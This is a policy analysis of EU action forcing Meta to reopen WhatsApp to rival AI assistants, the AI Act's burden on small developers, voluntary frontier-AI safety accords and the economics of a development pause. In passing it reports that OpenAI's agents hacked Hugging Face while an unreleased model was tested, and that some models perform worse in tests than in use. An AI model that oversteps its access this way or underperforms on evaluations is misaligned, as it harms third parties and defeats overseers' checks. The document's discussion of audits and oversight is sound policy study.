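| 16 February | Meta introduces a fee in Italy | About €0.057 for each reply |
| 11 March | Meta reopens WhatsApp in the rest of the EEA for a fee | €0.049 to €0.1323 for each reply, depending on the country |
| 13 May | Meta stops charging in the EEA | Free, initially for one month |
| 9 June | The Commission orders Meta to restore the old terms | Free for up to three years |

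At the March rates published by Dataconomy, the developer of an assistant with 100,000 users, each receiving ten replies a day, would owe Meta between about €18 million and €48 million a year in fees. Few start-ups could pay that for an assistant they offer free. Poke's developer said it would accept "reasonable" charges and preferred a price per user, according to *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action against Meta* (Ferrari and Crofts, 2026).

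In April the European Commission told Meta that the fee seemed to have the same effect as the ban. It also extended its case to Italy, according to the Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*. The June order gave Meta five working days to restore free access on the terms that applied before October 2025.

The Commission can impose interim measures only if it shows an apparent breach of competition law and an urgent risk of serious, irreparable harm. It had imposed them only once before under the current rules, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The case against Meta was easier to make because Meta had previously given competing AI assistants access to WhatsApp. Mondaq's *Must Meta Open WhatsApp To Competing AI Assistants?* explains that a company that has never had access must usually prove that it cannot compete without it, but the test is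 easier to meet when a dominant company withdraws access it once gave. The law therefore offers less protection to small developers that never had access, and it may make dominant companies more cautious about opening their platforms.

Defying the order could cost Meta up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the maximum fine would be around $20 billion. The Commission could add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover, or nearly $28 million a day. In the repeated game, these penalties lower Meta's gain from cheating (T). Meta's outside option (P) is also poor, because leaving Europe would forfeit a large part of its advertising income.

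Meta called the order "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). The complaint has some merit, because on 1 October Meta resumed charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers, so a European bakery may now pay for a service that OpenAI gets free. But OpenAI competes with Meta and the bakery doesn't, so Meta has an obvious reason to charge OpenAI too much.

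### The position in December 2026

Rival assistants still have free access in the EEA. The order lasts until the Commission decides the main case or until June 2029, whichever comes first. Meta has challenged the order in the EU's General Court, and its lawyers at Slaughter and May say they filed the appeal in August. Meta could still win, as the same court, then called the Court of First Instance, suspended a similar order against the data company IMS Health in 2001.

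Meta allows general-purpose assistants on WhatsApp only where the law requires it to. Its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) lists these places as the EEA countries, Brazil and Türkiye. Access is free in the EEA and, since 15 October, in Türkiye, but developers must pay to reach users in Brazil.

This list comes close to the comparison Keohane and Martin wanted, where the company and product are the same and only the rules differ. Liechtenstein, with about 40,000 people, has free access to rival assistants on WhatsApp, while Antigua, with twice as many, does not appear on the list. Meta is unlikely to have changed its terms for Liechtenstein alone. Liechtenstein benefits because it applies the EU's market rules, although it has no vote on them.

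The EU lets very small countries use the bargaining power of a large market, without Germany or France having to decide each time whether a neighbour's problem is worth a dispute. A realist could object that Brazil and Türkiye also made Meta change its terms without belonging to the EU, but both have large markets of their own.

### Did relief come soon enough?

The Commission issued the order about six months after opening its case, whereas a full investigation takes almost four years on average, according to Kirkwood. The case over Google's shopping search began in 2010, and the final appeal ended in 2024. Antigua has waited even longer for the United States to comply with its gambling ruling.

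Six months is a long time for a start-up. Meta had announced the ban nearly eight months before the order, and rivals in most of Europe faced either exclusion or the fee for about four of those months. A company with enough cash for a year would have spent a third of that cash while it lacked affordable access to WhatsApp. The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026) reported that Meta also launched a new AI agent for businesses a few days before the order.

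Italy acted before the ban took full effect. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law* attributes the Commission's slower pace to its procedures. Before issuing even a temporary order, the Commission goes through nearly the same written replies, access to documents and oral hearings as in a full case. These steps protect the accused company from a mistaken order, but they also prolong any harm to its rivals. Italy's early action was not enough by itself, because it had ordered access but had not yet settled what Meta could charge for it.

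Poke announced its return to WhatsApp two days after the Commission's order. ChatGPT returned on 13 July, almost six months after it had left, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. OpenAI could wait because most people reach ChatGPT through its own app and website. This supports Meta's claim that assistants can do without WhatsApp, but only for well-known assistants. Losing access to WhatsApp would do much more harm to a start-up whose assistant people use mainly inside a messaging service.

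Relief therefore came soon enough for Poke to resume its service in Europe. No published figures show how many users the smaller assistants lost or regained, so it is unknown whether they recovered their position against Meta AI.

### How the AI Act treats size

Competition law covers how a dominant company treats its rivals. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, addresses the risks of the technology and applies to developers of every size. It makes some allowances for small developers, but whether its strictest rules for models apply depends mainly on the computing power used to train the model.

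Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, follow EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also tell companies that build on their models what the models can and cannot do, which helps smaller developers. Developers who release a model under an open licence are exempt from some of these requirements.

The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. It presumes such a risk if training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps. The developer must test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

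If an AI processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in about 29 days. At a rental price of $2 an hour for each processor, the run would cost about $14 million, so most start-ups will never reach the threshold. But it applies to the training run regardless of the company's size. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the French developer Mistral passed it in 2024 with its Large 2 model, although Mistral was far smaller than Google.

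The threshold can also miss a capable model that needed little computing power. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 used about a third of the threshold amount, judging by the company's figures for its size and training data. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or number of users, and the developer of a model above the threshold can argue that it poses no such risk.

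Small companies can use simplified paperwork for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test a product under official supervision, and pay lower fees for some assessments.

The Act is less consistent in limiting fines for small companies. For most breaches, it caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. But the article on general-purpose models, as adopted in 2024, has no such exception and allows fines of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep fines proportionate, so it would be unlikely to impose the maximum on a start-up, but the possibility could still frighten investors.

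### What the Commission has used

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and fine the developer. It can also order the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer or withdrawn a model under these powers by early December. Four months would be very quick for a contested case, and the Commission may have obtained information without announcing it. So far it has acted against dominant AI companies mainly through its competition powers and the Digital Markets Act, a law for "gatekeepers", the large platforms that businesses need to reach customers.

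The Digital Markets Act allows the Commission to set out in advance what a gatekeeper must do. In January 2026 the Commission opened proceedings over Google's Android operating system, where rival AI assistants could not use some functions available to Google's Gemini, including voice activation and permission to act in other apps. In July it specified which functions Google must open to rivals and, in a separate decision, required Google to share search data with them, including with AI services that search the web. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) reports that Google has appealed against both decisions and asked the court to suspend them in the meantime.

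A small developer may find this approach more useful than Article 102, because it does not have to wait for the Commission to prove an abuse. The obligations still depend on the courts. In October an adviser to the Court of Justice recommended that it reject TikTok's challenge to its gatekeeper status. The judges follow such advice in about four out of five cases, according to Reuters' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*. Google, Meta and TikTok have taken their objections to the EU's courts. If a company loses there, the Commission's decision stays in force, whereas the United States can block a WTO ruling by appealing.

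### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Even identical rules can favour large companies, because some compliance costs don't grow with revenue. The figures below are illustrative and assume that each company spends €2 million a year on lawyers, testing and documentation. The last two columns apply the maximum fine for general-purpose models.

| Annual revenue | €2 million as a share of revenue | Maximum fine | Maximum fine as a share of revenue |
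|---|---|---|---|
| €20 million | 10% | €15 million | 75% |
| €200 million | 1% | €15 million | 7.5% |
| €2 billion | 0.1% | €60 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | 0.01% | €600 million | 3% |

If each company normally kept a tenth of its revenue as profit, compliance would use up the smallest company's entire profit and a thousandth of the largest company's. In practice the largest would probably spend much more than €2 million, since it would have more models to test and more users to protect. But it would have to spend €2 billion a year to lose the same share of its profit as the smallest.

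Published estimates are lower than €2 million, though they cover a different part of the law. In a 2021 study for the Commission on the draft rules for high-risk systems, Andrea Renda and colleagues estimated that a quality management system, the internal procedures for checking a product, would cost €193,000 to €330,000 to set up and about €71,000 a year to maintain. For a company with €20 million in annual revenue, the initial cost would be 1 to 1.7 percent of that revenue.

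Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, was more pessimistic that year in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*. He estimated that a business with a turnover of €10 million could pay up to €400,000 for one high-risk system and lose 40 percent of its profit. Renda and other researchers replied that many companies already had a quality system and that most AI products would not count as high-risk. Both estimates predate the rules on general-purpose models, so neither shows what a small developer of AI models will pay today.

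The burden also depends on what a small company does. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that adapts another developer's model usually takes on the duties of a model provider only if the changes use more than a third of the computing power required for the original training. The burden is heaviest for companies like Mistral, which are large enough to train powerful models but have far less revenue than their American competitors over which to spread the cost of compliance.

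### Pressure from Washington and from companies

American officials say the EU's digital rules unfairly target American companies, according to National Headlines' *EU orders Meta WhatsApp AI access for rival chatbots within five days* (2026). In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That November his commerce secretary linked lower tariffs on European steel to changes in the EU's digital rules. In December the Office of the US Trade Representative named European companies it might restrict in retaliation, including Mistral, a smaller AI developer of the kind the rules are meant to protect.

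Companies have applied pressure too. Meta refused in 2025 to sign the Commission's voluntary code for complying with the AI Act's rules on models. On 8 June 2026, the day before the WhatsApp order, Apple blamed EU rules for delaying its new AI version of Siri in Europe, and the Commission denied that the rules were to blame, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*. Withholding a product is a believable threat in a small country, but it costs a company far more in the EU, so companies have more often delayed products there than abandoned the market.

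Some of the pressure to delay the AI Act came from Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the European Commission to pause parts of the act for two years. The Commission refused to delay the duties on general-purpose models, which took effect that August, but the EU has since postponed the duties on high-risk systems. European companies wanted the delay as much as American ones did, so the postponement is weak evidence that Washington can dictate EU law.

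The Commission also kept using its powers against American companies. In July 2026, a month after the WhatsApp order, it fined Google a total of €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and for restricting app developers. American threats may have made the Commission slower or more lenient, but they did not stop it.

American companies were on both sides of the WhatsApp dispute, which probably helped. OpenAI, Microsoft and several American complainants stood to gain from the order, so Washington would have struggled to present it as an attack on the whole industry. A harder test would be a case with only European complainants and a single American defendant with close ties to the White House.

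### A government above both companies

Unlike a small state, a small developer can have a government with authority over both it and its dominant rival. Denmark had no court that could order President Trump to stop threatening tariffs, and Antigua could not collect a fine from the United States. Poke's developer, by contrast, could complain to a regulator with the power to fine Meta billions of dollars. The realist argument from anarchy therefore does not apply directly to companies inside a working legal system.

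When a dominant state takes the dominant company's side, a fine against the company becomes a dispute between governments, and the regulator has to consider what tariffs or chip restrictions might cost the whole economy. The EU can bear much more of that cost than Barbados could, and its common trade policy lets it retaliate as a bloc, as it threatened to do over Greenland. But every member has to accept some risk for the sake of a few small companies.

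EU law also cannot override what the US government controls within the United States. The Commission can require Meta to open WhatsApp to rivals because Meta offers the service in Europe, but no European court could have lifted the American order of June 2026 for a European start-up that had built its product on Fable 5.

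## Voluntary agreements among leading AI companies

Meta reopened WhatsApp to its rivals because the European Commission could fine it for refusing. No regulator has similar power over how fast companies develop frontier models, and some leading developers have signed voluntary agreements instead. Six large American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. On 9 November, ten companies, including the French developer Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security alongside six governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both.

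### What the companies promised

The heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic and xAI signed the accord for their companies, and co-founder Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. The accord is one page long, and in it each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. It will look especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that its models don't hack into other systems.
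2. An internal team will check that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will check it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes any faults.

None of this limits what a company may build or how quickly. The accord does cover training as well as release, which matters because OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July while the company was testing an unreleased model.

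ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports that the Paris developers agreed to publish their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to help qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to build mechanisms for interrupting them. Governments promised to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers and to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders, which worried Barbados.

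Governments, developers and researchers also committed to a common framework for testing. The tests would check whether an AI system could help with cyber attacks or weapons of mass destruction, and look for ways that people could lose control of it. The signatories would put any non-sensitive results in a public repository, in a standard format. A small developer or government that can't afford its own tests could learn a good deal from these results.

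### Who checks, and what a breach would cost

Under the White House accord, each company works with its own auditor. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards themselves. A company that finds its auditor too strict could presumably hire another. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, so outsiders may never learn what the auditors found.

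*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary. It creates no legal duties or penalties. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertised an audit it never held might face a lawsuit, but a promise of "robust" controls is much harder to enforce. The signatories accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but the law firm reads the accord as choosing self-policing over regulation.

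The Paris Call has no sanctions or binding deadlines. Diario Huarpe's *OpenAI y Microsoft respaldan un pacto global* points out that no international authority could order a company to suspend a model, and that, for now, developers control how their models are checked. Researchers want deep access to the models, while companies argue that too much access would expose weaknesses and sensitive data. Government testing institutes, which cooperate through an international network, can offer expertise, but developers still decide how much to show them.

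*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, criticised the text for lacking enforcement power. The signatories also set no shared limits on risk, so an evaluator can report how much a model helps someone design a pathogen but can't declare that the model has failed. The companies had promised more on this point in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. However, each company chose its own level, and nobody could penalise it for changing that level later.

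At the Bridgetown summit, two weeks after the Paris meeting, President Macron argued that developers should have to accept the Paris principles before selling in a market. A company that refused would lose sales, which lowers its outside option in the repeated game. But a company could easily accept the principles without following them if nobody checks. France would also need its EU partners' support, because the EU's common rules leave individual members little room to impose their own conditions on AI models. ABC Color's account of the Paris meeting lists the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) as participants, but no EU institution.

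Making market access conditional on signing would also put little pressure on the companies that most need it. Google could refuse to sign and go without a small market for a year, but a start-up that sells mainly in its home country could not.

### Who helped write the rules

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape a rule that is supposed to restrain them so that it suits them instead. Large companies can do this without bad intentions, because they have the experts and lawyers and are invited to the discussions about the rules.

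No smaller developer signed the White House accord, but several signed the Paris text, including Canada's Cohere, Germany's Black Forest Labs and Japan's Sakana AI. It is unclear who drafted either text, and signing is weak evidence that a company helped. Ten companies signed the Paris text, but executives from only seven attended the meeting, some by video, so at least three signatories had no executive in the discussion. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, did take part, but he can't speak for the smallest companies, since investors value Mistral at €21 billion and it expects revenue of at least €1 billion this year, according to UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026).

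In June 2026 US President Donald Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing frontier models, and in August the White House agreed on one with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that developers may voluntarily hand over a model for up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using a test that may be classified. Only a few companies attended the briefing, and the administration does not plan to publish the framework.

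Open-weight models appear to be outside the framework. Some observers told Nolan that this helps companies trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles before release. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models, seeing them as government-approved. Both effects are plausible, since a start-up selling to hobbyists would welcome the lighter burden, while one selling to banks might lose contracts because it couldn't get its model reviewed. A developer that hasn't seen the rules can't easily prepare for either effect.

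Companies also try to influence legislation. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that OpenAI published a full plan for federal regulation one day after the June order, in the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met leaders of Congress. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, OpenAI argued that democratic processes should settle the main choices. It also listed frontier developers' existing voluntary commitments and testing partnerships among the building blocks for new rules. If Congress built on these, the leading companies would have to change less than other developers.

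Officials need to hear from the people who build these systems, and rivals can read and criticize a published blueprint, so none of this proves capture. The private briefings are more worrying, because smaller developers can't object to a definition they have never seen.

### Amodei's proposal to pace development

Neither the accord nor the Paris Call slows AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on 12 September. He suggested three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, the industry would coordinate how fast it advances, and governments would cooperate globally (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, 2026). Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would match that commitment, and xAI's Elon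 Musk endorsed the essay. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The case for pacing again rests on the prisoners' dilemma. Each developer might prefer that everyone spent longer on testing, but fears falling behind if it alone does so. A common pace removes that fear. It would also protect companies far from the frontier, since a dangerous model can harm people who had no part in building it. This happened to Hugging Face, one of the smaller Paris signatories, in July.

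The case against a voluntary slowdown is that the leading companies propose it while they are ahead. They already have revenue, customers and the best models, while a company behind them loses months in which it might have overtaken them. An incumbent protecting its position and a worried scientist might well propose the same pause, so it is more useful to ask how a particular pause would change the gap between the leaders and the companies behind them than to ask about motives.

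### A four-month lead and a six-month pause

Suppose one developer is four months ahead of another, and both advance at the same speed when working. The leader has just reached the threshold that is supposed to trigger a six-month pause. The table shows each company's position in months of progress above or below that threshold.

| What happens | Leader after six months | Follower after six months | Gap |
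|---|---|---|---|
| Only the leader stops | 0 | +2 | The follower is 2 months ahead |
| Both stop on the same day | 0 | −4 | The leader is 4 months ahead |
| The leader continues in secret and the follower stops | +6 | −4 | The leader is 10 months ahead |
| Each stops on reaching the threshold, and both restart after six months | 0 | 0 | None |

If only the leader stops, the follower catches up after four months and then passes it, so a leader that expects this will not stop alone. If both stop on the same day, the gap stays at four months. If the leader secretly keeps developing while the follower stops, the gap grows to ten months, and the follower is worse off than if it had never agreed.

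The result of an honest pause also depends on details that a short declaration would probably leave out. In the last row, the follower may continue up to the threshold and both companies restart on the same date, which eliminates the leader's advantage. If each company instead had to wait six months from the day it reached the threshold, the leader would restart four months before the follower, restoring the old gap.

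A pause benefits the leader commercially even if it leaves the gap between the leader and the follower unchanged. Without a pause, the follower would match the leader's current model in four months. If both stop for six months from the same day, the follower needs ten, so the leader can earn money from that model for six more months before any rival matches it. A pause also hurts a follower that was catching up. A follower advancing one and a half times as fast as the leader would close the gap in eight months without the pause and fourteen with it. In that case the critics are right that pacing prolongs the leader's advantage, although the follower still gets whatever safety the pause provides.

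Assuming equal speed in the secret case may understate the leader's advantage, because the leader could use its unreleased system to help with research. If that doubled its speed, it would make twelve months of progress during the pause and finish sixteen months ahead.

### What competition law allows

AI companies that agree with each other to slow development may break competition law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, expressly including those that limit technical development. A pact between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to stop training larger models for six months would at least invite an investigation.

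An agreement among AI companies could violate competition law even if its purpose were safety. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence and told the engineers to take that argument to Congress. Companies have also misused cooperation on technology. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required.

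A judge could find it important that the carmakers held back a technology that would have protected the public, while an AI pause would hold back one that might endanger it. But companies cannot be sure of winning an antitrust case, even with a president's support. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' approval did not protect oil companies from antitrust law when Congress had not authorised that approval.

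Some forms of cooperation carry much less risk. Each company can pause or adopt audits on its own, as Anthropic did with its evaluators. Rivals can jointly ask a government for a law, and companies that slow down because a law requires it are not conspiring. Article 101 also exempts agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, as long as they restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition in place.

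Competition law can also help smaller developers get a say in technical standards. Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard normally raises no concern if any interested competitor can help write it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow the standard, and everyone can use it on fair terms. Six companies that set standards in private meetings can't rely on that assurance. Their meetings may still be lawful, but the companies would have to defend the effect on competition, and an excluded rival could complain.

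### What smaller developers would need from a shared body

The ten-month gap arises because the follower can't see what the leader is doing. If inspectors discovered the secret work after one month and the follower resumed immediately, the gap would be five months instead of ten. Every month of delay in detection adds another month to the gap, so inspectors need regular access to unreleased models and to records of how the company uses its processors. A test just before release comes too late. The August framework would reportedly limit employees' use of a model during the government's review, but only for up to 30 days and only once the model is almost ready to launch.

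Amodei's embedded evaluators are closer to what a follower needs, provided that they report to someone outside the company. They would only need to certify each month that the leader had kept to the pause, so they need not reveal its methods to rivals. Without that certification, the follower gives up its progress first and has to trust the leader, much as Ukraine had to trust Russia after sending away its warheads. The leader needs the same inspections of the follower, because a follower that cheated would produce the outcome in the first row of the table.

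A pause also needs a fair trigger. The AI Act's main test for stricter duties is the computing power used in training, which is easy to measure. Using the same test to limit development could penalise a company with less efficient methods. If the leader needs one unit of computing power to train a model of a given ability and the follower needs two, a limit of one unit would let the leader finish the model but stop the follower halfway. A threshold based on what a model can do would treat them alike, but ability is harder to measure, and some models may perform worse in tests than in use.

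Such a threshold must also apply to models that already exist. If the leader could keep using a model above the threshold while nobody else could build one, the agreement would create a privileged class, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did. Governments have not yet seriously debated this issue. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call for Control mentions capability thresholds but does not define them.

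Somebody then has to decide when a pause starts and ends, and the table shows how much those decisions matter. The leader would vote for everyone to stop on the same day, which preserves its four-month lead, while the follower would vote for a common restart at the threshold, which eliminates that lead. If only the leaders can vote, as in the accord's meetings on standards, smaller developers should expect a same-day stop. Giving smaller developers control would reverse the bias and might tempt them to set a threshold that stops only the leader.

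Giving every developer a vote could also make the body look like a cartel. To avoid this, governments could make the binding decisions themselves. They could use a rule like the one proposed for an AI version of Intelsat, under which several smaller members together can block a major decision. Developers of every size could advise the governments in public. France would then have reason to listen to Mistral, and Canada to Cohere, but a start-up in a country with no seat would still depend on foreign governments.

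A developer that must pass a test before release needs access to the testers. Suppose officials take the full 30 days for each review and can review only one model at a time. If the accord's six signatories each submit a model first, a smaller developer waits 180 days for its own review to begin, which is longer than the four-month lead in the example, even though every company faces the same rule. Reserved places for smaller developers, fees linked to revenue and published test methods would shorten the wait. Open-weight developers would also need a review that accepts their models, which the American framework does not appear to offer.
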